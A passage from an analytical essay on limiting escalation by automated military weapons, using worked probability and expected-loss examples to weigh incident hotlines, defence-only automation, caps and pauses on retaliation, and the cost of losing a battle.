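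Suppose two navies' drones meet 1,000 times a year, and in 1% of meetings one drone mistakes the other's move for an attack. With an *r* of 0.9, those ten mistakes would lead to a total of about 100 actions. If clear rules cut the error rate to 0.2%, the expected total would fall to 20, even if the weapons reacted as readily as before. Software would also follow such rules more consistently than a tired crew. But a rival can exploit a fixed rule. If American drones always turn away at 500 metres, Chinese boats could force them out of a strait. The agreement would therefore need to forbid deliberate blocking and require naval officers to meet regularly to settle complaints.

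After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". For the channel to work in a crisis, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who must answer a call. Even then, one side may refuse to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

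A phone call also cannot interrupt an exchange in which weapons fire every two seconds. It might prevent the bombing that a government orders an hour later, if the government believes what it hears. Suppose officials think an attack is equally likely to be deliberate or caused by a malfunction. They expect a government whose weapon malfunctioned to say so 95% of the time, but they expect a deliberate attacker to claim a malfunction 60% of the time. After hearing the claim, they should be only 61% sure it is true. If the caller also sends a sealed log that a deliberate attacker could forge just 10% of the time, they can be about 90% sure. A phone line would therefore be much more useful if both militaries kept logs and had decided beforehand which parts they could share.

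### Limits a state can set alone

A government can automate defence against missiles and drones without its rival's consent, while keeping human approval for attacks. In the earlier model, ten of each side's 100 launchers would survive a first strike. If country A's automatic defences save half of the 90 launchers it would otherwise lose, country B's threshold for striking first rises from 10% to 55%, the same as if A launched automatically on a warning. A defensive gun that acts on a false warning may shoot down an airliner, which is terrible but much less harmful than starting a war.

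The effect of defences depends on what they protect. Suppose A instead protects its cities with a system that can stop five missiles. The system hardly helps against a first strike by all 100 of B's launchers, but it halves the damage from the ten that would survive a first strike by A. A's own threshold for striking first then falls from 10% to about 5%, and B has more reason to fear an attack. Automating only the defence of retaliatory forces is therefore safer than automating all defences.

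Separating defence from attack also improves the cap on automated responses. A cap of three rounds could leave a ship defenceless against the fourth missile. But if the cap applies only to shots at enemy ships and bases, the ship's guns can keep stopping missiles until they run out of ammunition. Shooting down a missile gives the enemy's software much less to respond to than sinking the ship that fired it. A navy that automates only interception could bring its own *r* close to zero and stop most chains without its rival's cooperation.

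Pauses can follow the same rule. Unlike a stock exchange, a navy can pause only its own side, and an enemy who knows about a two-minute pause can use it. If the pause applies only to retaliation, the ship's defences keep working, but the enemy gets two minutes to fire again or escape. The navy might lose the chance to hit a mobile launcher, but an officer has two minutes to check the reported attack against what other ships have seen, and may discover that the supposed attacker never fired.

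Waiting to respond is safe only if the force can survive a first strike, so a military that plans to wait has to disperse its ships, aircraft and command posts beforehand. But dispersed units depend more on radio links that an enemy can jam. The military also has to give local commanders clear instructions for what to do if they lose contact, or it may end up relying on the automatic attacks it was trying to avoid.

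### When restraint costs a battle

Any of these limits could cause the side that adopts it to lose a battle. A capped weapon may stop just as it is winning, and a rival without limits will have planned for this. No design can rule out such a loss. Whether the limits are still worthwhile depends on how much harm the lost battle does compared with the accidental wars they prevent.

Suppose a government expects a 2% chance of a deliberate war each year, and instant retaliation would add a 0.5% chance of an accidental one. Count an accidental war as a loss of 100, and assume pessimistically that limits on automation would prevent every accidental war but make the government lose the first battle of every deliberate one. Preventing the accidental wars reduces the expected loss by 0.5 a year. If losing the first battle counts as a loss of 10, the limits add an expected loss of only 0.2 a year,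 so the government should keep them. If losing that battle means losing the war, a loss of 100, the limits add 2 a year and the government should drop them. The expected losses with and without the limits are equal when losing the battle counts as 25.

These figures assume that the limits do not make a deliberate war more likely. If an enemy saw the limits as weakness and the yearly chance of a deliberate war rose from 2% to 3%, the extra wars alone would add a loss of 1 a year, twice the loss that the limits prevent. A government can address this risk by first building automatic defences and dispersing its forces. Both make a quick win harder for the enemy, so the government can then add caps and pauses without inviting an attack. A country that keeps nearly all its aircraft at two exposed bases might lose the war in the first hour. Until it has moved or protected those aircraft, its generals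 will have a good argument against making any weapon wait.
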